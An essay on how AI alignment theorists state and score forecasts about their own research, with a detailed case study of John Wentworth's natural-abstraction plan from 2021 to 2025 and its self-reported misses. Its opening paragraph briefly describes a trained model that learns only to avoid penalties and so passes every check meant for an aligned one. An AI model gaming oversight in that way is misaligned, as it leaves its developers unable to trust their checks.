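# How Theoretical AI Alignment Researchers Forecast and Grade Their Own Research Agendas

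## How a forecast about one's own research is stated and scored

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because developers train these systems by rewarding behavior that looks good and penalizing behavior that looks bad, and a model that has only learned to avoid penalties can pass every check that a model with the intended goal would pass. The checks also weaken as models improve, because people eventually can't recognize a harmful action even when someone points it out. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 and has since returned to run it, guessed in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

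Most alignment researchers run experiments on current models, but a smaller group, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works mainly on theory. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks there, mentions ARC's reputation for being "unusually theoretical and abstract". A research agenda is a stated program of research with a goal, a method and reasons to expect the method to reach the goal. A foundational agenda seeks a theory of agents, abstraction or explanation as a basis for aligning AI, before or alongside experiments. The usual argument for starting with theory is that trial and error only works if you can tell which trials brought you closer, and for alignment nobody can tell yet. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued in *The Plan* (2021) that an engineer can keep lengthening glider flights indefinitely without getting any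 nearer to the moon.

Wentworth put the chance of his plan working in time at "better than 50/50". Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. Nobody can score either forecast yet. A theoretical agenda may have little to show for years, so people deciding whether to join or fund it can use estimates like these to weigh it against work that produces results sooner. Christiano's post advertises two jobs and argues that very few other options compete with the next few years at ARC. His estimate was therefore also part of a recruitment pitch, though that is no reason to think so low an estimate insincere.

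### Probabilities and scores

A forecast in words is easy to misread. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but their written advice to President Kennedy gave the Bay of Pigs plan "a fair chance of success". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), the general who wrote the advice thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Including the 30% estimate would have prevented that misunderstanding.

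A scorable forecast needs a probability and a rule, fixed in advance, for marking the forecast true or false. The forecast resolves when someone can apply the rule. Once enough forecasts have resolved, one can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 40% of the events they give a 40% chance will happen.

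The standard way to grade a set of probabilities comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up a problem that weather forecasters had by then argued over for more than half a century, namely what scale of goodness to use. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (pₙ − xₙ)²]

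Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right gets 0, one who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and one who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 no matter what happens.

A raw score means little without something to compare it with. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay on how forecasters fare by their own standards, compares it with the score that the forecaster's own probabilities imply. If a researcher gives each of ten results an 80% chance, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If only four of the ten arrive, her actual score is 0.40, which indicates that something was wrong with her 80% estimates.

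Calibration alone is a poor test of skill. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will be almost perfectly calibrated without showing any insight. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, note that a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, so they recommend the Brier score for identifying expertise. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and a "refinement" score, which measures how well the forecaster sorts events into groups that turn out differently.

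Splitting the score into calibration and refinement matters for anyone who often forecasts 50%. If two of ten such forecasts come true, the calibration part is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, the refinement part is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the total is 0.25. If five come true, the parts are 0 and 0.25. The total is the same, so you need the calibration part to tell the overconfident forecaster from the accurate one.

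Forecasters can take an inside view, estimating from the steps that remain in their own project and how long each should take, or an outside view, estimating from how similar projects have fared. Wentworth combined the two when he estimated how long it would take to turn his best available theory into something usable. He expected less than 12 months, but wrote 18–24 to allow for safety margins, some iteration and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. The outside view is harder to apply to a whole foundational agenda, because someone has to choose which projects count as similar. The odds look decent if the comparison is with the founding of thermodynamics, but much worse if it is with every attempt to found a new science, including the forgotten ones.

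### What a handful of misses can prove

When a court upheld a law that forecasters had given a 25% chance of surviving, a prominent journalist called the forecast wrong. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* argues that nobody can judge a single probabilistic forecast that way, because events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. The same caution applies to short lists of forecasts.

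If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten forecasts at 50% each, and the outcomes are independent, there are 1,024 equally likely patterns of hits and misses. One has no hits, 10 have one hit and 45 have two, so the chance of two or fewer hits is 56/1,024, or about 5%. Eight misses out of ten therefore only just reach the level at which many scientists would start to suspect something other than bad luck. Seven or more misses would happen about 17% of the time. A poor forecaster, who says 50% but whose true hit rate is 20%, would still pass this test by getting three or more hits about a third of the time.

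Ten forecasts is more than a theorist in this field is likely to have. With three independent forecasts at 50%, even a perfectly calibrated theorist has a one in eight chance of seeing all three fail. A theorist's forecasts also tend to rest on the same few ideas, so they succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, ten forecasts at 50% would all fail half the time, and counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence would be a serious mistake.

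Forecasts about long shots are harder to grade, because a failure barely favors one low estimate over another. Suppose one person gives an agenda a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, and the agenda fails. The first person gave failure a probability of 0.90 and the second gave it 0.99, a ratio of 1.1, so a reader who began undecided between them should now favor the second by about 52 to 48. It would take about two dozen independent failures of this kind to make the 1% view ten times as credible as the 10% view, whereas a single success would make the 10% view ten times as credible as the 1% view. Brier scores don't help much either, since after one failure the two forecasts score 0.01 and 0.0001, both close to the perfect score of 0. If ARC never reaches its most ambitious goals, that alone will be almost no evidence about whether 10% was a fair estimate.

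So a count of misses is weak evidence about whether alignment theorists are overconfident. But one case is enough for a reader to judge how a researcher reports a miss.

### Why so few of these forecasts resolve

Many forecasts about alignment theory use an event as the deadline instead of a date. Wentworth wanted his program finished before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Christiano's 10% applies to the period before broadly superhuman AI "obsoletes our labor". People disagree about what would count as either event. Such a forecast can be scored as a success as soon as the work succeeds, but as a failure only once the AI arrives or the author gives up. In the worst outcome these authors fear, nobody would be alive to score it. Until the AI arrives, the resolved cases are all successes or abandoned programs, so a hit rate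 computed from them would be meaningless.

A forecast about research also has to define success. The first step of Wentworth's plan was to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency", and two strangers would probably not agree on the day it was complete. Older forecasts have the same problem. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found mostly reasons why it is difficult to learn much from them. Anyone can look up the figure needed to score a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It is harder to score a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, since it could come true in different decades depending on whether wide access means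 thousands of people or billions.

Forecasts with vague odds often have vaguely defined outcomes too. Lehner and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, discuss a commercial forecast for 2006 that the nuclear crisis would "likely" end with Tehran backing down. Readers have taken "likely" to mean any probability from 0.3 to 0.8, and after a negotiated settlement every party could claim that the other had backed down. People who write such documents told the researchers that strict wording would stop them from expressing what they meant. They have a point, since a theorist who says she hopes to become less confused about agency may be reporting her aim exactly, and a sharper target might be less honest. But she can't later claim credit for accuracy. A partial remedy is to name in advance a person who will judge the outcome. Muehlhauser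 thinks this could make almost any vague forecast precise, though it would often be too expensive.

Some odds also depend on what other people do. Wentworth expected engineers to apply his algorithms to real neural networks while he moved on to other questions. If the algorithms had worked but no engineers had come, his forecast would have been hard to grade. The time available also depends on other people, since AI companies, not alignment theorists, largely determine when AGI arrives. A forecaster can handle this by making the forecast conditional, for example by giving a 60% chance of a working tool within two years if at least two engineers work on it full time. But a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition fails, which makes an already short record shorter.

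Muehlhauser lists two further reasons why we may learn little from a forecast, even one that resolves clearly. The first is the lack of a baseline. Random guessing on a question with three possible answers is right a third of the time, and an expert should beat that, but nobody knows the corresponding figure for "this agenda will produce a theory of abstraction". The second is weak incentives. Forecasters in the long-range exercises he examined often had no reason to think that anyone would check their forecasts, and as far as he could tell, no one connected with even the best-known exercises ever did.

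### Six verdicts

Suppose a theorist writes in January 2023 that she is 70% confident that by the end of 2024 she will have an algorithm that lists the concepts a trained image network uses. The outcome falls into one or more of these categories.

- Hit: by the end of 2024 the algorithm exists and does what she said it would do.
- Reported failure: the date passes without the algorithm, and she plainly calls this a miss.
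- Change of goal: she announces that she has dropped the algorithm, or the method behind it, and is now working on something else.
- Reframing: she describes the old aim in new terms, so that the forecast no longer applies or no longer looks missed. Perhaps the project was always about what a concept is, and by that measure it is going well.
- Lapse: her later reports don't mention the algorithm.
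- Not yet scorable: the date has not arrived, or the wording gives no way to tell a hit from a miss.

More than one heading can apply to the same forecast, as when a researcher admits a miss and changes her goal in the same paragraph. An outsider can establish some verdicts more firmly than others. A quotation is enough to show a reported failure. Calling a forecast lapsed means claiming that the researcher said nothing more about it, and a single forgotten forum comment could disprove that. Calling a change a reframing requires judging whether the new description clarifies the old aim or evades it, and reasonable readers will sometimes disagree.

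None of the middle four automatically discredits a researcher, either. Researchers should change direction when they learn they were heading the wrong way, but readers want a way to distinguish such a change from drift.

### When a change of direction is justified

When a researcher changes aims after a missed forecast, the change can be judged mainly by asking whether the researcher stated the miss, whether new evidence prompted the change, and whether the new aim comes with a new prediction that could fail. Two of these questions derive from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

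Lakatos thought that we should appraise whole research programs rather than single theories. A program has a "hard core" of central claims, which its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when observations go against them. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, for example, Newton's followers kept the law of gravitation and looked for another planet. Every program meets contrary facts and makes adjustments, so neither can distinguish good science from bad. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argued that the difference is whether the program predicts facts that nobody expected. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it returned on schedule after both men were dead. Marxists, in Lakatos's telling, made bold predictions that failed, such as that the first socialist revolution would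 come in the most industrialized society, and then explained each failure after the event. He called programs like Newton's progressive and programs like Marxism degenerating.

This is why the third question matters: an adjustment is justified when it exposes the program to a new risk. That standard needs some work before it applies to mathematics, because theorems don't predict observable events such as the return of a comet, but Lakatos had dealt with mathematics first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts his history of a conjecture about polyhedra, that the number of corners minus edges plus faces always equals two. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives four. One response is to say that the hollow cube was never a proper polyhedron. Enough exclusions of this kind reduce the conjecture to the claim that the formula holds for all the shapes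 for which it holds. A forecast can likewise be reframed in steps that are each defensible until no outcome would count as a miss. But some of the restrictions on polyhedra were real discoveries about which shapes obey the formula and why, so a new definition is suspect when all it does is rescue the old claim.

The case closest to alignment theory is probably Lakatos's complaint about Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence partially confirms scientific theories. Carnap's program kept generating sub-problems, and he solved enough of them to appear productive, but by the end he was writing technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Lakatos objected to a program that ends up working only on problems of its own making. He accepted solving a different problem from the original one if the new problem was at least as interesting. For a theorist, a new prediction can be a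 conjecture that might turn out false or a method that might not run. It should also be visibly related to the reason the research began.

The first question, whether the researcher stated the miss, comes from Lakatos's views on honesty, which were stricter than his views on persistence. In a 1971 essay, Lakatos wrote that a scientist may rationally stick with a degenerating program even after a rival has overtaken it, but she may not "deny its poor public record". The scores of the rival sides "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times". He considered it perfectly rational to take a risk but irrational "to deceive oneself about the risk".

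Lakatos gives less support for the second question. He thought that theorists often rightly ignore awkward results and follow the program's internal plan, so on his account a good change need not respond to new evidence. The question is still useful in practice, because a researcher who drops an aim after a counterexample, an impossibility proof or a failed experiment has learned something she can show to other people. If she drops it because the deadline was near or funders now prefer something else, the change may still be sensible, but it is not evidence about the old aim. A "no" to this question should count for less than a "no" to either of the others.

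Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and opponent, was among the critics who said these standards had no practical force. He argued that without a time limit, defenders of a degenerating program can always say it will soon recover, so the standards never tell anyone to stop. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programs, not giving advice, but he weakened this answer by adding that journals should reject papers from degenerating programs and foundations should refuse to fund them. A case from his own circle shows the risk of doing so. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, judged that the program explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported huge differences between the scores of successive generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental program regained the lead. The three questions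 are much more reliable for grading how a researcher handled a change than for judging which agendas deserve to survive.

Some theorists would reject such forecasts, arguing that exploratory theory can't run to a schedule. In their view, researchers can't predict when they will have an idea, and grading them on dates would lead them to pick problems they already know how to solve. Lakatos similarly wanted critics to treat young programs leniently, since they "may take decades before they get off the ground". Astronomers who believed the earth orbits the sun waited nearly three centuries for instruments good enough to detect the tiny shift in the stars that their theory required.

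This argument seems right about deadlines. A missed date is weak evidence against an agenda, and grading a forecast as a "reported failure" does not grade the research itself. The argument is less persuasive against stating odds, because people can give probabilities without knowing what will happen. A theorist who can't say when she will succeed can often still say what would convince her that she won't. Christiano thinks that if ARC's current bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. It is also awkward for alignment theorists to ask for decades, because most of them took up the work believing that powerful AI might arrive sooner.

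## John Wentworth's yearly updates to one plan, 2021 to 2025

John Wentworth has published the longest public series of forecasts and self-grades by any one alignment theorist. He posted *The Plan* in December 2021 and has written a progress update every December since. Readers know about several of the misses below only because he reported them himself. But he stops mentioning some forecasts without grading them, and his later posts contain fewer numbers than the early ones.

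### What the plan was supposed to produce

The plan rests on the idea of a natural abstraction, a summary of part of the world that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' speeds, so an observer who is slightly uncertain at first soon knows almost nothing about where a given molecule is going. Collisions can't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box, and after a short time those quantities contain everything that helps to predict the gas. Wentworth explained in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up with the same summary, because the gas itself limits what any of them can predict.

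The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, extends this to most of the world. It holds that a summary much smaller than the system itself contains the information that matters far away, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. Few people would dispute this for gases, but it is much less obvious for trees or for the things people value. Wentworth at one point put at least 85% probability on the things humans care about being natural abstractions, though he was less sure about human values themselves.

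If the hypothesis is true, an AI should contain concepts that roughly match ours. A researcher could find a suitable one and rewire the AI's planning to aim at it, a step Wentworth calls retargeting the search. In 2021 he wanted to build a "thermometer of abstraction" to find such concepts. It would take a trained network or a simulated world and list its natural abstractions in a standard format. He thought this tool could do for the study of agents what the thermometer did for the study of heat.

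The mathematics has changed since then, and the current version uses natural latents. Divide a system into parts, X₁, X₂ and so on, and let Λ be a candidate summary. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: to someone who knows Λ, the parts carry no further information about one another.
- Redundancy: someone who sees only one part can still work out Λ.

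Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two distant corners of a gas. You can measure it in either corner, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about the molecules in one corner by looking at those in the other.

These conditions are useful because they force different observers to agree. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and a second summary, Λ′, satisfies redundancy, so someone could compute Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two copies of Λ′ must be independent too. Two copies of one quantity can be independent only if the quantity is fixed, so anyone who knows Λ also knows Λ′. If an AI's summary and a human's summary each meet both conditions, each determines the other, even if the two minds have nothing else in common. The argument assumes that the AI and the human divide the world into the same parts, which critics have questioned.

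### Ten forecasts

The table lists the main forecasts in the series and how Wentworth reported them. "No verdict" means that no later yearly post grades the forecast, though he may have graded it elsewhere.

| Stated | Forecast | Odds | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | How he reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | The plan works before AGI | Better than 50% | When AGI arrives (his median was 10–15 years) | Not yet scorable | Lowered to below 50% in 2024; no odds in 2023 or 2025 |
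| Dec 2021 | Efficient abstraction algorithms ready to demonstrate | None ("expect/hope") | First half of 2022 | Missed | Reported failure, 2022 |
| Dec 2021 | The alignment field acquires a settled paradigm | None | About Dec 2026 | Missed, in his judgment | Ahead of schedule in 2022; reported failure, 2024 |
| Dec 2021 | At the least, he has a workable paradigm himself | None | About Dec 2026 | Not met by the end of 2025 | No verdict |
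| 2021, disclosed Dec 2022 | The whole plan takes about 8 years | Private estimate | About the end of 2029 | Not yet scorable | On schedule in 2022; not mentioned since |
| 2021, disclosed Dec 2022 | About 3 of the 8 years go to core theory | Private estimate | No firm date; end of 2024 if theory came first | Unfinished at the end of 2025 | No verdict |
| Dec 2022 | The field converges on decoding networks' internal language | 40% | Dec 2023 to Dec 2024 | Probably missed | Covered by the 2024 verdict on the paradigm; the 40% not mentioned |
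| Dec 2023 | Experiments on an image generator lead to a simple product | None ("if and when") | None | Dropped after 3–4 months | Reported failure, 2024 |
| Dec 2024 | Excitement about reasoning models is overblown | "Median guess" | None | Looks wrong | No verdict |
| Dec 2024 | If it is overblown, an AI winter follows | "Likely" | About the end of 2025 | No winter | No verdict |

The table contains no hits, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the forecasts can't be scored until about 2030 or later and several others are versions of one bet, that the field would converge on Wentworth's problem. Although this is the longest series of its kind, only the 40% guess can be graded in the standard way, since no other forecast has both a numerical probability and a deadline that has passed. The convergence didn't happen, so the guess gets a Brier score of 0.16, slightly better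 than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

### "Pretty well!"

In December 2022, a year into the plan, Wentworth wrote that it was going "Pretty well!" He explained that his original odds of "better than 50/50" were an outside view that allowed for delays and bad surprises. His private inside view in 2021 was that the plan would take about eight years. He expected to spend about three on the core concepts and five on crossing the theory-practice gap, which means turning a mathematical result into something that works on real systems. Progress so far felt in line with the eight-year estimate or slightly ahead of it. Because he had expected things to go worse than his inside view suggested, he became slightly more optimistic.

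This is a weak basis for optimism. Nobody else could check the eight-year estimate, because he hadn't published it, and his evidence that the plan was on schedule was another gut feeling. Also, if a forecast allows for delays, almost any first year looks like good news, because most of the delays are still to come.

Wentworth said in the same post that he had missed the only dated deliverable. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of the year, and that "basically didn't happen". In 2021 he had written "expect/hope", which is slightly stronger. He and another researcher had tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A similar attempt on a small image-generating network worked "quite well". He spent the rest of the time on theory,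 training new researchers and conferences, and he called accepting nearly every conference invitation a mistake.

To his credit, he also noticed a pattern that his critics would take up later. Theory had moved considerably faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, which he described as a potential red flag that theory was losing touch with reality. He wasn't too worried yet, because the gap between expectation and outcome was small.

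His optimism about the field had more support. He wrote that by early 2022 he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, another alignment theorist, had all arrived at roughly the same problem from different directions. Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside neural networks, seemed to be approaching it through experiments. This led him to estimate a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of networks.

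He changed the plan's target in the same post. In 2021 the second step had been ambitious value learning, meaning an AI that learns human values correctly and optimizes for them. Now he wanted to find out by experiment which targets could be expressed in an AI's own concepts. One candidate was corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He had ignored corrigibility until Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, persuaded him in conversation that anyone who wants to teach an AI human values has to solve the mathematics of corrigibility anyway, because humans value it. He made the change openly, giving the argument that had persuaded him and making a new forecast that could prove wrong. But the change made the original odds harder to score, because "the plan works" now covered more outcomes than it had a year earlier.

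In his 2022 update, Wentworth reported a satisfying proof about the mathematical form that natural abstractions take. A few months later, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote in *Natural Abstractions* that the proof seemed not to work, judging from private communication with him. The next yearly post does not mention the problem, so a reader who followed only the series would still think the proof worked.

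### The 2023 critique

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote the most thorough outside examination of the agenda. They met Wentworth to check that they understood him, showed him a draft and turned two of his proof sketches into full proofs. They thought natural abstraction was an important subject and were glad someone was working on it, but they were much less convinced by the agenda's progress.

Wentworth began the project in April 2021 as an empirical test of the hypothesis, and developed the theory to make the test feasible. He gave himself six months before re-evaluating, as he recalled in the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Chan, Lang and Jenner's most damaging point was that he had been optimistic in April, September and December 2021 about running experiments soon, yet there had still been no major test by March 2023. They couldn't tell whether the agenda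 was much closer to one than it had been two years before.

They also found gaps between the theorems and the claims that Wentworth drew from them. He had called it "basically proven" that low-dimensional summaries capture whatever matters far away, but the theorems didn't address dimension at all. Other objections concerned the definitions:

- The theorems described what survives at infinite distance, whereas useful concepts live at finite distances. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing next to it, but noise would wash it out long before it reached another galaxy.
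- The definitions depended on how one divides up the system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each one's position tells you which side the other is on. Describe the same pair by their midpoint and the distance between them, and the redundancy disappears.
- The theory covered what information a mind has but not how the mind stores it. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, yet is useless to a reader without the key.

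Wentworth conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" about the proof of low dimension, and that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. He disagreed about the division into parts, arguing that the physical world is local and so there is a preferred way to divide it. One of the critics replied that a midpoint and distances seemed like a perfectly reasonable description of a group of particles. Wentworth also defended his informal style. He argued that premature formality makes work easier to defend without making it more likely to be true.

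Within the year, Wentworth presented the agenda's best theoretical result, natural latents, in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). Natural latents need no infinite system and tolerate approximation, so they dealt with the first objection on the list, which he had agreed was a real problem. Research programs should respond to criticism this way, but nobody had forecast the result, so it gets no credit in the table. The objection about storage has lasted longer, and late in 2025 he still listed how minds represent natural abstractions as an open problem.

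The 2023 post contains no new odds for the plan. Wentworth gave a probability of success only for someone else's approach, the hope that ordinary training with rewards will happen to produce an aligned AI, which he put at about 10%. The abstraction thermometer reappears under the name "pragmascope". In 2021 he expected algorithms for it within months, but by 2023 he thought a future "grand theorem" would probably make it possible, and he gave no date for the theorem.

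### A major mistake and a lost hope

In the 2023 post, Wentworth wrote that he and his collaborator David Lorell had been experimenting with an image-generating network for a couple of months. If the work went well, they meant to turn it into a simple product. A year later he reported that they had spent three to four months trying to "speedrun" the theory-practice gap by taking the easiest and crudest option at every step. They had planned an image editor that worked on natural latents inside the network, so that each edit would feel like changing a thing in the picture. It did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure. He called the project "a pretty major mistake".

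This self-grade is very clear, and Wentworth's answer to a reader makes it more useful. The reader remembered that a similar experiment had worked "quite well" in 2022 and asked what had changed. Wentworth replied that the degree of success had been about the same both times. In 2022 he had been content to move anything in the picture in any natural way, whereas the editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head. Similar results therefore got a good grade in 2022 and a failing one in 2024, and readers of the first report could not have known how low the standard was. This is a strong argument for stating the standard before running the experiment.

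At the end of 2024 the pair were working on a second image-generator project, and Wentworth said they might write more about it. The 2025 post doesn't mention it. This is a very mild lapse, since he had promised nothing, but a paragraph on whether the project worked would have been useful because the agenda's critics mainly complain about a lack of experiments.

The 2024 post also contains the largest revision in the series. Much of Wentworth's optimism had come from the hope that the field would soon have a paradigm (a shared set of questions and tools), after which progress would accelerate. He had largely given up on this hope, and his probability of a good outcome was now "definitely below 50%". Earlier that year, he and Lorell had estimated that they would need to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought this gain was plausible because working with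 Lorell had already roughly tripled his output.

If being on track meant finishing within about ten years, one of Wentworth's two scenarios for AI at the time, that estimate implies the work would have taken thirty to forty years at their existing pace. Two years earlier he had thought seven years remained. He softened the news by saying that the results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. That may well be true, but 2020 was before the plan and its forecasts. His own multiplier implies that he was well behind the standard he set in 2021.

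### Who was to blame for the missing paradigm

Wentworth explained the lost hope at length in a postmortem published the same month, *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He argued that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of important ones. He called this "streetlighting", after the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

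Wentworth offered two mechanisms, selection and flinching. In selection, a newcomer spends months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Another newcomer works on an easier topic and has results to show, so he stays and funders keep paying him. In flinching, a researcher glimpses the hard part of a problem, doesn't see where to start, drifts back to an easier part and justifies the move afterwards. Wentworth thought that people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc could make progress on the hard parts, and he blamed a recruiting pipeline that drew on ordinary science undergraduates. He admitted that all this was unfair to the researchers he was describing.

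The post clearly reports a failure, two years before the forecast fell due. It is less satisfying as an explanation of the miss, because Wentworth blames only other people. In 2022 he had seen theorists and experimenters converging on his problem, but in the postmortem he doesn't revisit that evidence or ask why it misled him. The convergence may never have existed, or other researchers may have looked at natural abstraction and seen less in it than he did, as Chan, Lang and Jenner had. One of those three, looking back on *Natural Abstractions*, wrote that people now discussed the subject much less than in 2023. The reviewer guessed that this was partly because Wentworth was writing about it less and no longer mentored in the main training program for newcomers, and partly because people were now more excited about newer areas such as evaluations and AI control.

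Readers disagreed about the postmortem. One reviewer disputed some of its facts and argued that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a correct preference for tractable problems. Another found the account of flinching insightful but disliked the premise that a field must aim straight at one big problem. An organizer of ILIAD, the theory conference Wentworth held up as a good example, thought such blanket dismissals were silly. One reply was that theory may be the real streetlighting, since a mathematician can always produce another elegant result about a toy model without finding out whether it applies to anything.

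The postmortem also leaves part of the 2021 forecast ungraded. Wentworth wrote that the field would have a paradigm in about five years, or at least that he would have a workable one himself, whether or not anyone else joined him. If that second version, which comes due about now, turns out to be wrong, the behavior of other researchers can't excuse the miss.

### Reasoning models

In 2024, Wentworth also saw two possibilities for how much time remained. OpenAI had just introduced o1 and o3, models trained to reason at length before they answer. He thought either such models would reach "criticality", the ability to improve themselves across the board without human help, in perhaps two to three years, or the excitement was very overblown and AGI was still about ten years and one major breakthrough away. His median guess was that the excitement was overblown, though he was not very confident.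 If so, he thought an AI winter, a collapse of interest and investment, was likely within a year or so.

The evidence since then has gone against him. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a length as reached when a model succeeds half the time. AI could complete tasks of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks whose answers can be checked. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, the kind of work used to build better AI.

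This doesn't settle the narrow question. METR measured performance on tasks, mostly in software, and a model that can do a day's programming can't necessarily improve itself without help. Wentworth's window of two to three years also doesn't open until the end of 2026. But "very overblown" looks wrong, and the absence of a winter is further evidence against it. If a reader in 2024 gave 60% to the overblown view, took "likely" to mean a 70% chance of a winter on that view, and expected no winter otherwise, the 60% should have fallen to about 31% when no winter came.

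When Wentworth predicted an AI winter in 2024, he already had some reason to doubt this kind of forecast. Around 2014 he had told a professor that the deep learning boom would end in another winter. In 2021 he said that a winter still wouldn't shock him, but that the models behind such predictions had "lost an awful lot of Bayes Points", meaning that their predictions had repeatedly been wrong.

In 2021, and again in 2023, Wentworth wrote that if AGI seemed only 18 to 24 months away, he would stop developing theory and build something from the best understanding available. Under the faster of his two 2024 scenarios, the time to switch would have come by mid-2026 at the latest. In the 2025 post, he gives no such number. He writes that he and his collaborator mostly plan to stay with foundations "until very late in the game", because if AI ends up doing much of the alignment research, people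 will still need to understand the subject well enough to tell progress from slop. That is a serious argument, but he also made it in 2023, when he still included the rule about switching.

### The next foothold

*The Plan − 2025 Update* is mostly a list of open problems. Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold on natural abstraction, arguably the only rigorous one so far, and says the task now is to find the next one, a search he describes as "wide open, very exploratory". The update includes no odds for the plan, no estimate of when AGI will arrive and no report of whether the pair became three to four times as productive.

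The open problems fall into two groups. The first concerns the world itself. Natural latents may identify which quantities belong in a high-level description of a gas or a circuit, but they reveal little about the laws that relate those quantities, or about how to fill in realistic detail from the summary. The second concerns minds, specifically how the structure of the world ends up inside a trained network. Wentworth says he understands this side less. In 2021 he expected "selection theorems", which show what features training or evolution tends to produce, to get him most of the way to his goal once the work on abstraction was done. In 2023 he reframed this line of research around singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, and thought its developers were heading in the right direction. By 2025 he considered the theory probably necessary, but said it didn't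 answer the central question.

This is hard to reconcile with his estimate of three years for the core theory, even given his remark that theory and application would overlap. After four years, he had one foothold and was looking for a second. He may still be right that the foothold is real, and an honest list of what is missing is more useful to a fellow researcher than a probability would be. But such a list can't turn out to be wrong in the way a forecast can. One reader asked how his timelines had changed since 2024. Another told him that he didn't seem to be making much progress relative to how close he had said he was.

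The clearest news from 2026 so far comes from a former communications manager at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organization, who began studying natural abstractions full time with Wentworth in January. According to this new colleague, Wentworth has never properly written down a great deal of the theory, and doing so was one of the year's tasks. This partly supports Wentworth's defense that outsiders can't judge the work from what he has published, and partly explains why so few have joined it. The entry on *Natural abstractions* in an online catalog of alignment research estimates that the whole effort has between one and ten full-time researchers, including people who work on related theories of their own. Wentworth published his last three yearly posts between December 29 and 31, so his own assessment of 2026 may be only weeks away.

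### The defense from robust bottlenecks

Wentworth's general answer to the charge that his plan keeps changing is that he works on robust bottlenecks, meaning problems that block many different plans, rather than trying to make any particular plan happen. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 couldn't have known which design would win, but could have worked on making prototypes quickly and seeing the electric fields inside them, which would have helped with nearly any design. When Wentworth changed the plan's target in 2022, his daily work stayed the same, and he took this as a sign that the approach was working as intended.

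*The Plan − 2023 Version* contains his fullest case that abstraction is such a bottleneck. Interpretability researchers keep finding that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and he thinks this is because they guessed at the units of meaning instead of discovering them. Theorists who want to define a self-copying agent, such as a bacterium, first have to say what makes one thing a copy of another. He suggests that even philosophy is largely about working out precisely what people mean by their concepts.

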